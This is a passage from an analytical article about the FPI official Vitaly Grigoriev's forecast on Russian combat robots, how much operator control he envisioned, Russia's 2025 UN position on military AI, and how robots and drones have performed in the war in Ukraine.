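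RT also described, as background, Unicum, a software package from the United Instrument Manufacturing Corporation that can run a group of up to 10 robots, divide roles among them and choose one as "commander". This implies much more autonomy than Grigoriev described. A reader could take the passage for his words, but RT does not quote him on Unicum.

### How much autonomy he had in mind

A machine may be called a robot whether or not a person directly controls it. In 1991, for example, the Russian colonel A. A. Korabelnikov defined military robots to include both machines that need a person's direct involvement and machines that follow built-in instructions.

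A person steers and fires a remote-controlled weapon from a distance. A partly automated weapon does some of the work itself, such as finding a route or tracking a target, but a person decides what to attack. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each one. Grigoriev's word "operator" fits remote control best and partial automation almost as well. It rules out an army of machines with nobody in charge, but not quite a machine that picks its own targets while an operator watches.

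He had been more specific a year earlier, on 8 June 2015, when he told RIA Novosti about an android, probably an early version of FEDOR, that the foundation had shown Putin in January. Sputnik's *Russia Begins Development of Ratnik-2 Future Soldier Gear* (2015) has the fullest English account. The android would clear mines and do other dangerous jobs that did not require precision. An operator would control it remotely from "a normal environment" while it worked in the danger zone. Grigoriev said it was "not designed to run around with an assault rifle" because tracked and wheeled vehicles already existed for that. The Moscow Times covered the same interview in *Russia's Terminator-Style Killer Robot to Learn to Run* (2015), a headline that is hard to reconcile with his description.

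In that interview he also announced that the FPI had finished a brain-computer interface. According to RT's *Russian combat android will be able to run* (2015), the interface used electroencephalography, which picks up the brain's electrical activity, and federal agencies had already asked about taking over the intellectual property. The Moscow Times reported that it would let people control robots with their minds. This is still remote control, because a person gives the commands, though without a joystick.

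Grigoriev's public remarks on partial automation begin with the Marker ground robot. In July 2019 he told TASS that Marker was primarily a platform for testing autonomous control, group interaction, artificial vision and navigation. TASS's report also mentions software for detecting various targets, and does not attribute this detail to him. Such software does part of an operator's job, but a person or machine must still decide whether to shoot.

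In TASS's *Russia's top brass to hold firing tests of latest combat robot* (2020), Grigoriev announced that the robot would undergo driving and firing tests that August, together with Defence Ministry units. The article includes nothing about whether a person or the software would aim. His remarks of February 2021 about combat robots up to the fifth generation also leave this unclear. TASS does not explain how the generations differ, so a higher number may or may not mean more autonomy.

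### Remarks by other FPI officials

Journalists often credit the views of Grigoriev's colleagues to "the FPI" or even to Russia, so readers can easily attribute them to him. For instance, someone else gave an early version of his 2016 forecast. In August 2013 the foundation agreed to finance a "soldier of the future" project at the Kurchatov Institute, a research centre in Moscow. According to The Moscow Times' *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers* (2013), an unnamed representative of the foundation said the project aimed to move a person as far as possible from enemy fire and give him control of the robots fighting for him, not to create a "fully equipped cyborg". Grigoriev had run the FPI for half a year by then and may well have agreed, but the article does not name him.

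Grigoriev wanted to move the human operator to safety, but his deputy Sergei Garbuk talked about building an artificial one. In June 2015, within a day or so of the android interview, Garbuk predicted that Russia would have robots driven by advanced artificial intelligence in seven to ten years, according to RUSSOFT's *Russia hopes to create robots with artificial intelligence within 7-to-10 years* (2015). He described a "man-made operator" that could replace people in solving difficult problems, such as controlling combat engineering or identifying terrorists in a crowd.

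In March 2017 Alexei Kononov, an FPI expert, told Sputnik (2017) that Russia needed at least three national test ranges for combat robots, one each for naval, ground and aerial machines. He wanted to test the robots both on their own and alongside crewed weapons.

Vitaly Davydov, another deputy, told RIA Novosti on 21 April 2020 that robotic "brothers" would gradually replace living fighters and could act "faster, more accurately and more selectively than people". *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia* (Atherton, 2020) correctly names Davydov, but its headline attributes the prediction to Russia as a whole. "More selectively" means that machines will be better at telling targets apart, a claim absent from Grigoriev's 2016 forecast. Grigoriev was Davydov's superior and may have shared the view. The FPI's 2018 proposals on AI standards are no better evidence of what he thinks,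 since they were the work of an institution.

### Who decides to fire

Grigoriev has made no known public statement on who should decide to fire, what happens when a machine mistakes its target, or what the law should forbid. His remark about the android and the assault rifle concerned the machine's practical uses, not a moral or legal limit, and he also said that other robots could carry weapons. He may have opinions on these questions, but news agencies mostly asked him about projects and deadlines, and rules for using weapons are a matter for the Defence Ministry. Still, the FPI developed an armed robot under him, and who approves an attack matters at least as much as where that person sits.

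The Russian government addressed all three subjects in its 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI. It placed responsibility for using an AI weapon on the official who assigns the weapon's mission and orders its use. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and argued that AI can reduce errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. It said a human operator "or the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene, and it counted limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of use as forms of human control. The English version is an unofficial translation, but the Russian text, *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*, also says that states need not rely solely on direct control. The government lists continuous monitoring by an operator only as one possible way to reduce risk. The operator Grigoriev describes would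 easily meet these terms, but so might a weapon that chose its own targets within a set area and time. Russia's official position therefore allows considerably more autonomy than he has described in public. The government also holds developers responsible for their decisions to develop such weapons, and those developers would seem to include the FPI.

### The forecast and the war in Ukraine

In his forecast, Grigoriev assumes that machines will do the fighting, that their operators will be out of reach, and that strength in robots will decide wars. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has tested all three assumptions, with mixed results.

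The prediction that machines will do the fighting has largely come true in the air. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in an interview published on 31 July 2026 that drones accounted for about 95 per cent of the losses Ukraine inflicted on Russian forces along the front, according to NV's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says*. Fedorov wants robots to do the fighting wherever possible, so he has a reason to prefer a high figure. But even if the true share were two-thirds, drones would still account for most of the losses.

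Ground robots have made slower progress, but they have now taken positions without infantry. In February 2026 the Modern War Institute described an attack by Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade on a heavily fortified Russian position near Kharkiv. Drones carrying explosives struck first, then a robot on a one-way mission breached the defences and another uncrewed vehicle followed, with no Ukrainian soldiers in the ground assault.

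In April, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that uncrewed platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war, and that the Russians there had surrendered. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* noted that he did not identify the operation, and pointed to the 13th National Guard Brigade, known as Khartiia, which had also mounted a ground assault using only machines. It is hard to say which brigade was first, but the Khartiia assault matters more as evidence that the method can be repeated.

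Lev Pashko, chief of staff of Ukraine's Azov brigade, told a symposium in Washington that ground robots were "workhorses" rather than replacements for soldiers, and that infantry still held the line. *A robot doesn't bleed*, razomua.media's report on his talk, also describes the best counterexample, an armed ground robot that held a position in eastern Ukraine for 45 days with no soldier beside it. However, people still had to reload and service it regularly. Fedorov thinks sensors and other means could replace much of the front-line infantry, but Pashko was describing what the army does now.

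**Operators will be out of reach.** The machine-only assaults support Grigoriev on this point, at least for the minutes when attackers would otherwise have to cross open ground. But other people have to load the robots, repair them and recover them when they break down, and those jobs can bring them within range of enemy fire. The enemy also has good reason to hunt for operators, since killing one may stop several machines.

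Jamming is also a problem. An operator who depends on a radio link can lose the machine when the enemy disrupts the signal, and the link is usually harder to maintain from farther back. More autonomy would help, because a robot that can finish its task alone does not need a constant signal, but it would also give the operator less say over each shot. Grigoriev might need such autonomous weapons to put his operators fully out of the enemy's reach, yet he has never discussed how they would be controlled.

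People have so far kept that control, which makes Grigoriev's prediction of a human operator more accurate than Garbuk's prediction of an artificial one. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher who once worked in Ukraine's defence ministry, told Nover that her military contacts considered themselves "so far from real killer robots" (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). A year later, Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's new AI centre, still thought that full integration of AI across the battlefield might be several years away, according to the Associated Press' *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* (2026). Even after the capture that Zelensky announced, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) advised readers not to worry about real-life Terminators yet.

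The premise that strength in robots will decide wars is the least secure, partly because Grigoriev may not have said exactly that. RT's statement that uncrewed systems will determine future warfare is a paraphrase, not a quotation. Fedorov, on the Ukrainian side, has similarly predicted that victory will depend on technological superiority and using robots as much as possible (NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*).

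The war only partly supports them. Tsvok credits AI with helping Ukraine hold territory and reduce the risk to its soldiers against a larger and better-resourced enemy, but Ukraine's heavy use of drones had not won or ended the war by the time Fedorov spoke. Russia also has reasons to catch up. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* suggests that poor performance and low morale among Russian troops in Ukraine could make robots more attractive to Moscow, because they are cheap and reduce losses and the need for manpower. If both armies have plenty of robots, neither gains much from them alone, and the outcome again depends on factories, money and the number of people each side can still send to the front.
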